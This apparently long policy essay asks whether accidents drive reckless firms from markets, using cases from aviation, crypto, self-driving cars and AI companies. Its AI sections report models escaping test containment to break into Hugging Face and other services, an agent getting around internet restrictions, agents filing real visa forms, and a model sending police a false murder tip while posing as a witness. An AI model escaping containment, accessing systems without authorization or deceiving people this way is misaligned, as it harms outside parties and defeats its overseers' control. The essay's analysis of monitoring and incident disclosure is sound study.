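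In a November 20 filing, the states also asked the court to exclude models trained on the sensitive data. They cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had made companies destroy models built with improperly obtained data. Jones supports this demand because a model can retain personal details from conversations after the company deletes them. He adds that deleting the conversations would not remove any commercial advantage the company had gained from children's chats.

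Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed less than three weeks earlier, won the auction for the platform on December 1. Its bid was worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, up from an opening offer of $10 million. Character.AI had asked the court to keep the buyer's backer secret, but *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the buyer's owner as Octave Fund I, a New York venture fund. Disney will pay $20 million for certain legal claims and a license to some of the technology. The court is due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8, and Character.AI expects to complete them around the end of the month.

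The states appear to have won part of what they wanted. No accounts of users under 18 will go to Smirks and Pangs, according to the company's own announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). But the states had also objected to selling chats that adults wrote when they were minors. Excluding current minors' accounts does not cover those chats, and it does little for children who registered as adults. The announcement lists the AI models among the assets being sold and does not mention removing any that learned from children's conversations.

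If the court approves the sale, Character.AI's product will stay on the market after the company leaves it. The company had planned to close the platform if it found no suitable buyer, so the auction may have kept the bots online. Smirks and Pangs promises to maintain high safety standards, but it has no record to judge that promise by. The founders are at Google. Karandeep Anand, who joined as chief executive in 2025 to improve the company's reputation for safety, left for Disney a month before the bankruptcy.

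### Larger chatbot makers facing similar suits

Koebler argues that many AI companies have costs like Character.AI's. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic survive because they can keep raising money, and Meta and Google because they can pay for chatbots with advertising revenue. He goes too far in concluding that the economics of AI don't work, since Character.AI was an entertainment app that never earned more than $2.8 million a month from subscriptions. But he is right that a richer owner could have absorbed its losses, since an extra $100 million a year would be a minor expense for Google.

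OpenAI faces similar accusations. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued it over his suicide that April. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and that OpenAI had rushed its safety testing to release a model before Google could. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help. That November, lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI, four of them over suicides.

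A $50 million award would have equaled more than nine months of Character.AI's revenue at its peak, but less than two days of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. The Raines' lawsuit did not deter OpenAI's investors either. In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, investors bought shares from OpenAI employees at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, up from $300 billion that spring.

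Some of the evidence against Meta, a larger company, is stronger than anything known about Character.AI. In August 2025 Reuters published internal Meta guidelines that had allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passage. Because Meta had approved the rules in writing, the evidence does not depend on anyone having been hurt. Meta still remained one of the most profitable companies in the world.

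The surviving companies changed their products. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raine suit, and in January 2026 Meta said it would block teenagers from its AI characters while it built a new version. Fear of lawsuits and regulators probably drove these changes more than any loss of customers did. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that AI companion apps earned $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as in the same quarter of 2023, before any of these families had sued.

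## OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI after serious incidents

Character.AI was a small company that had mostly stopped developing its own models. Frontier AI developers, whose models are among the most capable, have far more money. Three of them, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and xAI (Grok), have had serious incidents since the end of 2025. All three products are still on sale, although xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX.

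### OpenAI's slow disclosures

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into accounts on several other services.

Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI did, and announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It had told law enforcement but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. For five days the public knew about the accident but not which firm was behind it, so no customer or investor could have held it against OpenAI.

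OpenAI disclosed the rest over the next two months. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions two days after the announcement. On July 28 OpenAI added that its models had used accounts on four other services during the same incident. It published a full technical report on August 26, and on September 25 it disclosed that it had notified "dozens of third parties" whose websites or services its models might have harmed or entered improperly, including governments and universities. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI's security fiasco explodes*, accused the company of stalling and of calling attacks "interactions." OpenAI had promised a much broader review of its models' behavior after the break-in, which takes time, but the public did not learn how many outsiders were involved until ten weeks after Hugging Face raised the alarm.

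European law may not have required OpenAI to report any of this. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the rules may not cover the model OpenAI blamed, which it had built only for internal use.

### Whether OpenAI was reckless

The best evidence of carelessness at OpenAI comes from its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May, one of its teams saw models reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. The managers who dealt with a related failure in early July did not grasp how serious this was and let the tests resume. On many other projects, OpenAI ran software that flagged dangerous plans in its models' written reasoning, but it did not run the software on these tests. OpenAI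 estimates that the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

Leaving a working safeguard switched off resembles Uber's decision to disable Volvo's automatic braking, but this case lacks a careful competitor. On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found three such incidents among more than 141,000 test runs. OpenAI was careless by its own standards, but it was not clearly more careless than Anthropic, its closest rival.

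### Two training pauses

OpenAI imposed the heaviest known costs on itself. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and began rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also moved staff to security and safety work. OpenAI called the cost and delay to its research significant but gave no sum.

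The second pause was wider. On September 20, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then halted all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported. OpenAI said the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and done more security testing. On October 23, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the stronger containment under which the company was resuming training.

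The break-in did not affect OpenAI's products or its customers' data. ChatGPT and the service that other companies build on kept running during the September pause, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. The pauses delayed future products without interrupting current sales, so they were much less disruptive than the suspension that took Cruise's driverless cars off the road. But they may have been more expensive than they look, because a developer that falls a few weeks behind can lose customers to a competitor's newer model.

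OpenAI seems to have learned from the break-in. It now requires monitoring of every training run and test in which its stronger models use tools. When one of the most severe alerts goes off, staff must stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In July the models had unapproved internet access for 11 days before a security alert led staff to investigate. In September the restrictions failed again, but the first alert came within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later, 北京商报 reported.

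Outsiders demanded relatively little. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for complete records of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing, which was less than three days of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. By July 27 OpenAI had agreed to neither, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reported that Delangue was not suing and had said he believed OpenAI meant no harm. A negligence claim does not require malice, so he was giving up a possible source of pressure. He may have had commercial reasons, since Hugging Face depends on AI developers' goodwill and OpenAI had offered it special access to its security tools.

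OpenAI also let two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate how its models had behaved. The groups published their own report on the incident on the same day as OpenAI's. They could only advise the company, not stop it from operating.

### Anthropic's visa forms and false police tip

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed a different set of incidents, which did much less damage but took longer to come to light. Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's real website after practice environments failed to load. They filed one in May and 19 in August. EconoTimes (2026) reports in *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* that the department had not processed any of them when they were discovered.

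In a separate test on July 18, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder, posing as someone who might know about the case. The tip went to spam and never reached the center that vets such information, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable."

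Anthropic told the police about its model's false tip in a murder case 81 days after the model sent it. Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 days, so most of the delay reflects poor monitoring rather than concealment. The other nine days are harder to excuse, because a false tip can mislead investigators or hurt the victim's family. Anthropic's conduct still differed from Cruise's false report to regulators, since Anthropic found the tip itself and published an account two days after telling the police.

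Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described these cases as having "minimal real-world impact" and as much less serious than the break-ins Anthropic had reported in July. This fairly describes the known effects, but luck and other people's precautions, such as the police department's spam filter, were partly why they were so small.

Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior. After the July incidents, it had already moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and frozen part of its training setup, 北京商报 reported. Even if each engineer cost $1 million a year, the total would be about $150 million, or half a percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue of $30 billion in April 2026. The products they would otherwise have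 built may be worth more than the engineers cost.

The company also hired METR for an investigation of at least eight weeks. In its own September review, Anthropic reported finding "recklessness" in its models, meaning a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. This behavior by the models would count against the company only if a careful competitor would have noticed and corrected it sooner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, which the UK's AI Security Institute found while testing an Anthropic model. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so it bore at least part of the responsibility.

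### The White House order to disclose

The US government at first relied on cooperation. On September 29, two months after the Hugging Face break-in became public, the White House announced an executive order and a voluntary safety agreement with AI companies. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). On October 4, President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, 2026, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*).

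Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that Anthropic's visa applications led to the task force's first action. The task force told AI companies to report any rogue behavior by their products and correct it immediately. Cross adds that companies must cooperate with law enforcement and that the White House called the requirement "not optional." A week later, the task force began work on a 120-day timetable, with a warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But the administration had not specified penalties for companies that fail to report, according to *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), an automated news summary from AiSeek.

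Twenty unprocessed visa forms led to a compulsory rule within days, whereas an earlier break-in at a private company led to a voluntary agreement after two months. Officials may act faster when the government is the victim, or the visa forms may have exhausted their patience after a summer of similar disclosures.

The order addresses a weakness, since customers, investors and courts cannot respond to an incident they have not heard of. But it could discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, and it received a public rebuke for them. A developer that never searched would have had nothing to report. To avoid rewarding companies that do not search, the government would also have to require companies to monitor their models, and would have to check that they do.

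### Grok's sexualized images

At the end of December 2025, users of Musk's social network X began asking Grok to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less. The results appeared publicly on X, and some showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

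The evidence that xAI was reckless is stronger than the evidence against OpenAI or Anthropic. In August 2025, xAI gave its image generator a "spicy" setting that allowed nudity. A reporter at The Verge soon found that it made topless videos of Taylor Swift, even though the reporter had not asked for nudity. OpenAI and Google banned sexual images of real people, although users sometimes got around the bans. So xAI was selling something its main competitors were trying to prevent, and it knew months before the scandal how people could misuse it.

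Regulators reacted within two weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on January 10 and 11, 2026. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation on January 12, and California's attorney general followed on January 14. The European Commission opened an investigation on January 26, and French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices on February 3. Some of these authorities can impose large fines, but only after investigations that often take years.

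X first limited image generation on its platform to paying subscribers. On January 14 it announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Malaysia lifted its block on January 23 and Indonesia on February 1, so neither block lasted much more than three weeks. These blocks are the closest thing to a permit suspension that any of the three developers has faced.

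Investors and large customers stayed. On January 6, with the scandal already in the news, xAI announced it had raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than its target. The investors had probably agreed to invest before the scandal broke, so the deal is weak evidence that they didn't care. On January 12, the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the US military would use Grok on its networks. The following month, news outlets reported an agreement to use it in classified systems too.

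The Pentagon treated Anthropic, one of xAI's more cautious competitors, much worse than xAI. In late February 2026 it moved to cut off the company, which had refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was about limits on military use rather than accidents, but it shows that a large customer may prefer to buy from a less restrictive supplier, even if a competitor is more careful.

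SpaceX bought xAI on February 2 in a deal that valued it at $250 billion. Grok stayed on the market, and in September *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) listed SpaceX among the top four US AI developers. A simple count of companies that disappeared after a scandal would still include xAI, just as a simple count of airlines would include ValuJet. Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI, so the price is not an independent measure of how much the scandal reduced xAI's value.

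Ordinary customers could not have put xAI out of business quickly as long as Musk and his investors were willing to cover its losses. Bloomberg reported that the company lost $1.46 billion in the third quarter of 2025 on revenue of $107 million. If every customer had left, its losses would have risen by about 7 percent at most.

### Money before and after the incidents

None of the three companies was publicly traded when its incident came to light, so economists cannot measure abnormal returns as they did for airlines. The next best evidence is the price investors paid, or expected to pay, for a stake. For xAI, economists can compare the prices before and after the scandal with those of its competitors.

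| Company | Valuation in fall 2025 | Valuation in February 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $183 billion | $380 billion | 108% |
| OpenAI | $500 billion | $730 billion, before new investment | 46% |
| xAI | About $200 billion, according to press reports | $250 billion | 25% |

xAI's value rose 25 percent after the scandal, less than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, which suggests that something held it back. The scandal may have contributed, but xAI also had much less revenue than its competitors, and these prices cover only the first weeks of the scandal. The starting figure is also uncertain, because Musk denied reports that xAI was raising money at that price.

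Anthropic's incidents came later. In mid-September, six weeks after its July disclosure, many investors expected it to go public at a valuation of $2 trillion, according to Olson, so the break-ins had evidently not scared them off. Pandey (2026) reported in *AI's four colliding crises* that by early November the projected valuation was roughly $600 billion below what investors had hoped for a few months earlier, a fall of 30 percent if they had hoped for $2 trillion.

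The visa forms and the police tip became public between those two dates. Over the same period, investors were asking whether the industry's enormous spending would ever pay off, technology shares were falling, and the chipmaker Nvidia was losing value amid a scandal about its chief executive. Little of the $600 billion can therefore be confidently attributed to Anthropic's disclosures. Even at $1.4 trillion, Anthropic would be worth more than three and a half times the valuation investors paid in February.

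In March 2026, OpenAI closed its last large funding round before the break-in, at a valuation of $852 billion. Only a later valuation or its sales figures could show whether the break-in hurt the company commercially. Its own reports on the incident give no figures for revenue, subscribers or business customers.

Sales figures would need careful reading too, because the whole market was growing so fast. Anthropic's annual rate of revenue more than doubled between February and April 2026, from $14 billion to $30 billion. Suppose a developer's revenue would have grown by 50 percent over six months, but an accident costs it a tenth of its customers. Its revenue still grows by 35 percent (1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35), and a simple comparison of before and after would show a thriving business. The damage appears only beside competitors that grew by the full 50 percent:

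effect of the accident = developer's growth − competitors' growth = 35% − 50% = −15 percentage points

No competitor is a good comparison for OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins nine days after OpenAI did, so if customers disliked both companies equally, comparing the two would show no effect. Google had no comparable scandal that summer, but it earns most of its money from advertising.

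There is also little reason to expect a large effect. Most of the people OpenAI and Anthropic harmed were not their customers, just as Elaine Herzberg was not an Uber customer. ChatGPT and Claude worked as well for subscribers after the disclosures as before.

### The outages of November 2026

The developer was known in all these incidents. In mid-November 2026, however, a string of failures across the United States grounded flights, delayed emails and blocked bank transactions, and nobody could say at first who was responsible. Fortune wrote in a November 17 headline that the White House was "starting to admit" that bank accounts and airline tickets were "under attack from rogue AI."

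A day later, the same magazine published a different explanation. Forlini (2026) reported in *'A failure of implementation'* that officials had ruled out a coordinated cyberattack. Advanced AI models had been finding software flaws so quickly that companies were rushing to install patches, some of which broke other systems. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to the outages at several large banks and to one at the National Security Agency, but this does not explain the grounded flights.

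Several parties might share the blame for a failed bank payment: the software maker that wrote the flaw, the AI developer that sold the model that found it, and the bank that installed the fix without enough testing. Criminals who might have exploited the flaw also gave the bank good reason to hurry. Bank of America had 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors fixing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Anthropic's product therefore helped cause the rush, but without it the flaws would still have been there for attackers to find. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse.

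Aviation investigators can usually recover the wreckage and identify the company that made the fatal mistake within a year or two. Forlini found it hard even to divide responsibility between the AI tool and the person who approved its suggestion. If customers had abandoned an AI developer on November 17, they would have acted on an explanation that changed by the next day. Audi's American buyers similarly abandoned the company in the 1980s over an explanation that later changed.

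### Distrust of the whole industry

When people cannot tell which developer is to blame, they may turn against all of them. After OpenAI's break-in, other companies worried more about new laws than about winning OpenAI's customers. Dozens of AI companies formed an alliance to develop open-source security tools, and many signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed the letter, and OpenAI and Google added their names later. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, explains that safety advocates expected such models to catch up within months, with guardrails that users can sometimes remove. Companies that had nothing to do with the break-in faced a possible ban because of it.

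Companies that call for caution face the same distrust. In September four leading US developers endorsed a possible pause in AI development. Olson reports that critics, including White House officials, suspected them of wanting rules that would protect their lead. Some skeptics also questioned whether METR was independent enough to assess Anthropic, because of personal and financial ties between the two. If outsiders don't trust an assessor, a careful developer can't credibly distinguish itself from a reckless one.

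Global stock markets fell on the Monday after the four companies endorsed a pause. Shares in the DC-10's maker had also fallen when regulators grounded the plane.

Pandey describes a collapse of trust in the whole industry and reports that Democrats planned a series of AI bills for the new Congress. Voters also opposed data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. These votes are weaker evidence of distrust over accidents, because people also object to data centers for local reasons such as electricity prices and noise. A backlash against the whole industry can hurt every developer, but it gives each one little reason to be more careful than its competitors.

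The companies seem to expect a political reaction. In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers were privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that disrupts banking, power, water or the internet. According to The News International's summary of the report, *OpenAI, Anthropic prepare for public backlash after catastrophic AI event* (2026), many industry leaders thought a major incident was inevitable within six to 12 months. OpenAI confirmed that it runs such exercises but said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic did not comment.

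Planning for a disaster is sensible and doesn't show that the companies have neglected to prevent one. Their plans also covered the laws that might follow, and they were already briefing members of Congress, hoping to shape any emergency legislation. A developer that expects Congress to decide its future after an accident has a reason to spend money on lobbying as well as on safety.

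## How fast and how accurately accidents removed firms

Most of the firms with strong evidence of recklessness survived their accidents, and most of the firms that left the market took more than a year to do so. The table covers 25 companies or business units that had an accident or a comparable failure. It leaves out FTX, which collapsed because of fraud, and Synapse, whose closure caused much of the harm to its customers.

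The evidence is "strong" if the firm's conduct before the accident clearly showed that it was taking or hiding serious risks. It is "some" if the firm was careless but may have been no worse than its competitors, or if the evidence is disputed or came out late. These grades are judgments, and a few could be a step higher or lower.

| Firm | Accident | Evidence of recklessness | Outcome | Months to exit | What removed it | Where its assets went |
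|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OceanGate | Submersible imploded, 2023 | Strong | Exit | Under 1 | Loss of founder and vessel, lack of money | Vessel destroyed |
| DMM Bitcoin | Theft, 2024 | Weak | Exit | 7 | Decision to close after the theft | Customer accounts to a competitor |
| Cruise | Pedestrian dragged, 2023 | Some | Exit | 14 | GM, after a permit suspension | GM |
| GoPro (drones) | Power failures in flight, 2016 | Weak | Exit | 14 | Competition, thin margins | GoPro dropped the product |
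| TuSimple (US) | Truck hit a barrier, 2022 | Some | Exit | 20 | Hydron affair, lack of money | Company moved into animation and games |
| Mt. Gox | Thefts from 2011 | Some | Exit | 29 | Missing coins | Creditors |
| Air Florida | Washington crash, 1982 | Some | Exit | 30 | Overexpansion, recession, fare wars | Midway Airlines |
| Character.AI | Teenage user's suicide, 2024 | Some | Exit | 32 | Computing costs, hastened by lawsuits | New owner, if the court approves |
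| Uber (self-driving) | Pedestrian killed, 2018 | Strong | Exit | 33 | Costs, investor pressure | Aurora |
| Tesla | Autopilot deaths from 2016 | Strong | Survived | – | – | – |
| ValuJet | Everglades crash, 1996 | Strong | Survived | – | – | Same business, renamed AirTran |
| Boeing | 737 MAX crashes, 2018–19 | Strong | Survived | – | – | – |
| Coincheck | Theft, 2018 | Strong | Survived | – | – | Sold to Monex |
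| xAI | Sexualized images, 2025–26 | Strong | Survived | – | – | Sold to SpaceX |
| Pony.ai | Test car hit a divider, 2021 | Some | Survived | – | – | – |
| Virgin Galactic | Fatal test flight, 2014 | Some | Survived | – | – | – |
| Amazon (drones) | Repeated crashes from 2021 | Some | Survived | – | – | – |
| Knight Capital | Mistaken trades, 2012 | Some | Survived | – | – | Merged with GETCO |
| OpenAI | Models broke into Hugging Face, 2026 | Some | Survived | – | – | – |
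| Anthropic | Models broke into outside systems, 2026 | Some | Survived | – | – | – |
| Waymo | Cars entered closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Weak | Survived | – | – | – |
| Joby | Prototype lost, 2022 | Weak | Survived | – | – | – |
| Vertical | Prototype lost, 2023 | Weak | Survived | – | – | Lender took control |
| Matternet | Two drone crashes, 2019 | Weak | Survived | – | – | – |
| Bybit | Theft, 2025 | Weak | Survived | – | – | – |

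Two of the seven firms with strong evidence of recklessness left the market, as did two of the seven with weak evidence and five of the 11 in between. If accidents selectively removed reckless firms, the firms with strong evidence against them should have left far more often than those with weak evidence. The groups are so small that moving only Cruise and Character.AI into the strong-evidence group would raise its exits to four out of nine.

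If a change of owner counted as an exit, the claim would have slightly more support. Adding Coincheck, xAI, Knight and Vertical would bring the exits to four of seven in the strong group and three of seven in the weak one. But the four firms that changed owner all kept selling or developing the same product, and Musk controlled both sides of the xAI deal.

The median exit took 20 months. In five of the nine exits, another company has taken over, or is about to take over, the product, the staff or the customers. Uber and the investors and employees of its self-driving unit kept a financial interest, and Chapman and Hull reported that they would together own 40 percent of Aurora. If the court approves Character.AI's sales, its technology will have two users instead of one, because Disney's license is perpetual, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales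 Auction*.

### Why famous cases can mislead

All 25 firms in the table had an accident, after which some closed and others stayed open. Argo, Starsky, Lilium, Volocopter and Braniff, which are not in the table, closed without a comparable accident. Firms that stayed open without an accident are missing.

Crypto exchanges are the only industry here with counts of both closed and surviving firms, with and without a breach. In Moore and colleagues' study of 80 exchanges, about 60 percent of those that closed had no known breach, so a list of famous hacks would have missed them.

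Publicity also biases the evidence of recklessness. Robbie Miller's email about Uber's cars became public because a woman died, and similar emails may exist at companies whose cars have hit nobody. The table probably also misses small firms that closed within weeks of an accident and got no press coverage. If there were many of these, accidents remove firms more often than nine times in 25, though it is harder to say whether they remove the reckless ones.

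### How much selection ordinary accidents can do

A simple calculation shows what accidents could achieve under favorable conditions. Suppose a careful firm has 0.1 serious accidents a year on average, a reckless one has 0.5, and the accidents occur independently. If each accident ends the firm with probability q, the share of firms removed after t years is

1 − e^(−q × accident rate × t)

With equal numbers of careful and reckless firms at the start, and no new ones, the results are as follows.

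| | Careful firms removed | Reckless firms removed | Reckless share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every accident ends a firm, 1 year | 9.5% | 39% | 40% |
| Every accident ends a firm, 2 years | 18% | 63% | 31% |
| Half of accidents end a firm, 1 year | 4.9% | 22% | 45% |
| Half of accidents end a firm, 2 years | 9.5% | 39% | 40% |

Accidents do select against reckless firms. A firm that has an accident in the first year has about an 80 percent chance of being reckless (39 ÷ (39 + 9.5)). But among 100 firms, serious accidents must put about 24 out of business to lower the reckless share from 50 to 40 percent in the first year.

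The 80 percent also depends on how common reckless firms are. If only ten firms in 100 are reckless, about four of them have an accident in the first year, and so do eight or nine of the 90 careful firms. In that case, roughly two-thirds of the firms that accidents remove are careful ones.

New firms slow the process further. If a new firm replaces each one that leaves, and half of the newcomers are reckless, the reckless share never falls below about 17 percent.

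The calculation assumes that a firm leaves the market as soon as it has its accident. If a reckless firm carries on for 20 months, the median in the table, it has a 57 percent chance of another serious accident before it leaves. Uber and Cruise reduced that risk by operating very little in the meantime, but Mt. Gox took new deposits until it shut down.

It also assumes that all firms do the same amount of business. A careful firm with one-fifth of a reckless firm's accident rate but five times its traffic has just as many accidents. Waymo had more than half of the crashes in the IIHS count, although it has the best safety record in its industry, and the busiest crypto exchanges were the most likely to suffer a breach. Customers who hear only about the number of accidents will tend to punish the largest firm.

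### Rare catastrophes

Rare accidents remove reckless firms very slowly. Suppose a reckless firm causes a catastrophe once in 100 years on average and a careful firm once in 500. After three years, 97 percent of the reckless firms have had no catastrophe. Even if every catastrophe ends the firm that caused it, the reckless share of the industry falls only from 50 percent to 49.4 percent in that time. Removing half of the reckless firms would take 69 years, or 139 if only half of catastrophes ended the firm.

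Outsiders can learn very little from a firm's clean record in these conditions. With the ordinary accidents above, three years without one would lower the probability that a firm is reckless from 50 percent to 23 percent. With rare catastrophes, the same period without one would lower that probability by about half a percentage point.

Meanwhile, the public is still in danger. If an industry has ten such reckless firms, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe within three years is 26 percent. The catastrophe would be strong evidence against the firm that caused it, but the other nine would still be operating.

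One way around the problem is to judge firms by smaller failures, which happen far more often. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, report that fatal accidents in US aviation occurred about once in three million flights, but the nine largest airlines averaged 3.1 accidents and 18 serious incidents a year between 1986 and 1996. A regulator that collects incident reports can compare airlines long before one of them has a crash. This works only if firms with many small failures are also the most likely to have a large one, and if firms report honestly.

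### What predicted exit better than recklessness

Firms that were short of money were more likely to leave the market after an accident. Ten of the 25 firms were short when they had the accident or ran short later, and seven of those ten left. Of the other three, new investors rescued Knight and Vertical, and Virgin Galactic may still run out of money. Of the 15 firms with enough money, only Cruise and DMM Bitcoin left, and the owners of both could have afforded to keep them going.

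This comparison somewhat overstates the role of money. Almost any firm that closes will look short of cash afterward, and Mt. Gox was short because of the thefts. But small firms also leave more often than large ones in industries where the cases weren't selected for their accidents. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* tracks thousands of oil and gas producers in Texas. In 1998, about 11 percent of the smallest fifth left the industry, compared with 4 percent of the largest fifth.

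Having a parent company is a poor predictor of whether a unit stays in the market after an accident. Alphabet, Amazon and Branson's Virgin Group paid for their units to continue, while Uber and GM got rid of theirs. The outcome seems to depend on whether the parent still expects the unit to be worth its cost. The number of products a company has is an equally poor predictor. A company with many products usually survives an accident, but it can also drop the dangerous one easily, as GoPro did. Joby, Vertical and Matternet had no other products and kept going.

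Candor with regulators affects how harshly they react. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date for the suspension. The DMV accused Cruise of misrepresentation, but it did not close the company, and CBS News reported that Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers. Boeing also survived a criminal charge of misleading its regulator. Dishonesty probably makes a company more likely to leave the market if it needs a permit and has competitors ready to replace it, but two or three cases cannot establish that.

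### Removing risky firms before they have an accident

A 2001 Texas law removed risky firms faster and more accurately than most of the accidents in the table did. It required oil and gas producers to buy coverage for environmental damage that they could not pay for themselves. Insurers based the price on each firm's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

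Starting in March 2002, the rule took effect for each producer when it renewed its annual license. The state assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose a later date. This let Boomhower compare exits just before and just after the rule began. He estimated that the rule raised the share of firms leaving by 5 or 6 percentage points, from about 10 percent. In its first year, 28 percent of the smallest fifth of producers left, up from 17 percent the year before. Among the largest fifth, the share stayed at 7 percent.

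Many of the reckless firms seem to have left. The American Economic Association reports that the small producers with the worst environmental records left and that production moved to larger companies with better records. Departing firms abandoned about 16 unsealed wells a month before the rule and about three a month afterward. The rate of rule violations fell by about 23 percent. Some careful small producers must have left too, because they could not afford the coverage.

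Even here, most of the wells stayed in use under new owners. That was good for safety in Texas because the new owners were generally stronger, but wells are often sold to weaker firms, and a dangerous well can then end up with an owner that has less to lose. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026), a study of well transfers in four states, found that low-revenue wells tend to pass to firms with lower revenue. After these transfers, the wells are 5 percentage points less likely to be sealed at the end of their lives, according to *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (University of Michigan Ford School, 2026).

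Self-driving cars could have had a similar check. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, the NTSB recommended that Arizona make developers apply before testing and have experts evaluate their plans for managing risk. If Arizona had already done so, Uber would have had to explain, before testing there, how it would keep its operators attentive.

### Whether deterrence and learning do the work instead

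Defenders of the market can accept all of this and reply that exits are the wrong measure, because markets improve safety mainly through deterrence and learning.

The 25 cases cannot show whether fear makes firms more careful, because a firm that became careful enough to avoid accidents would not be among them. There is better evidence from ordinary workplaces. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared employers picked at random for inspection with similar employers that were not picked. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces (plausible range 2 to 18 percent), and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms were more likely to close.

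In the calculation above, the industry's average accident rate would fall by about 13 percent in a year if every accident ended a firm, and by about 7 percent if half of them did. Inspections achieved a similar reduction without an accident having to happen first. For rare catastrophes, the average rate would fall by only 0.3 percent in a year even if every catastrophe ended a firm. Nobody knows whether inspections reduce catastrophes as much as they reduce everyday injuries, but even a small reduction would exceed 0.3 percent.

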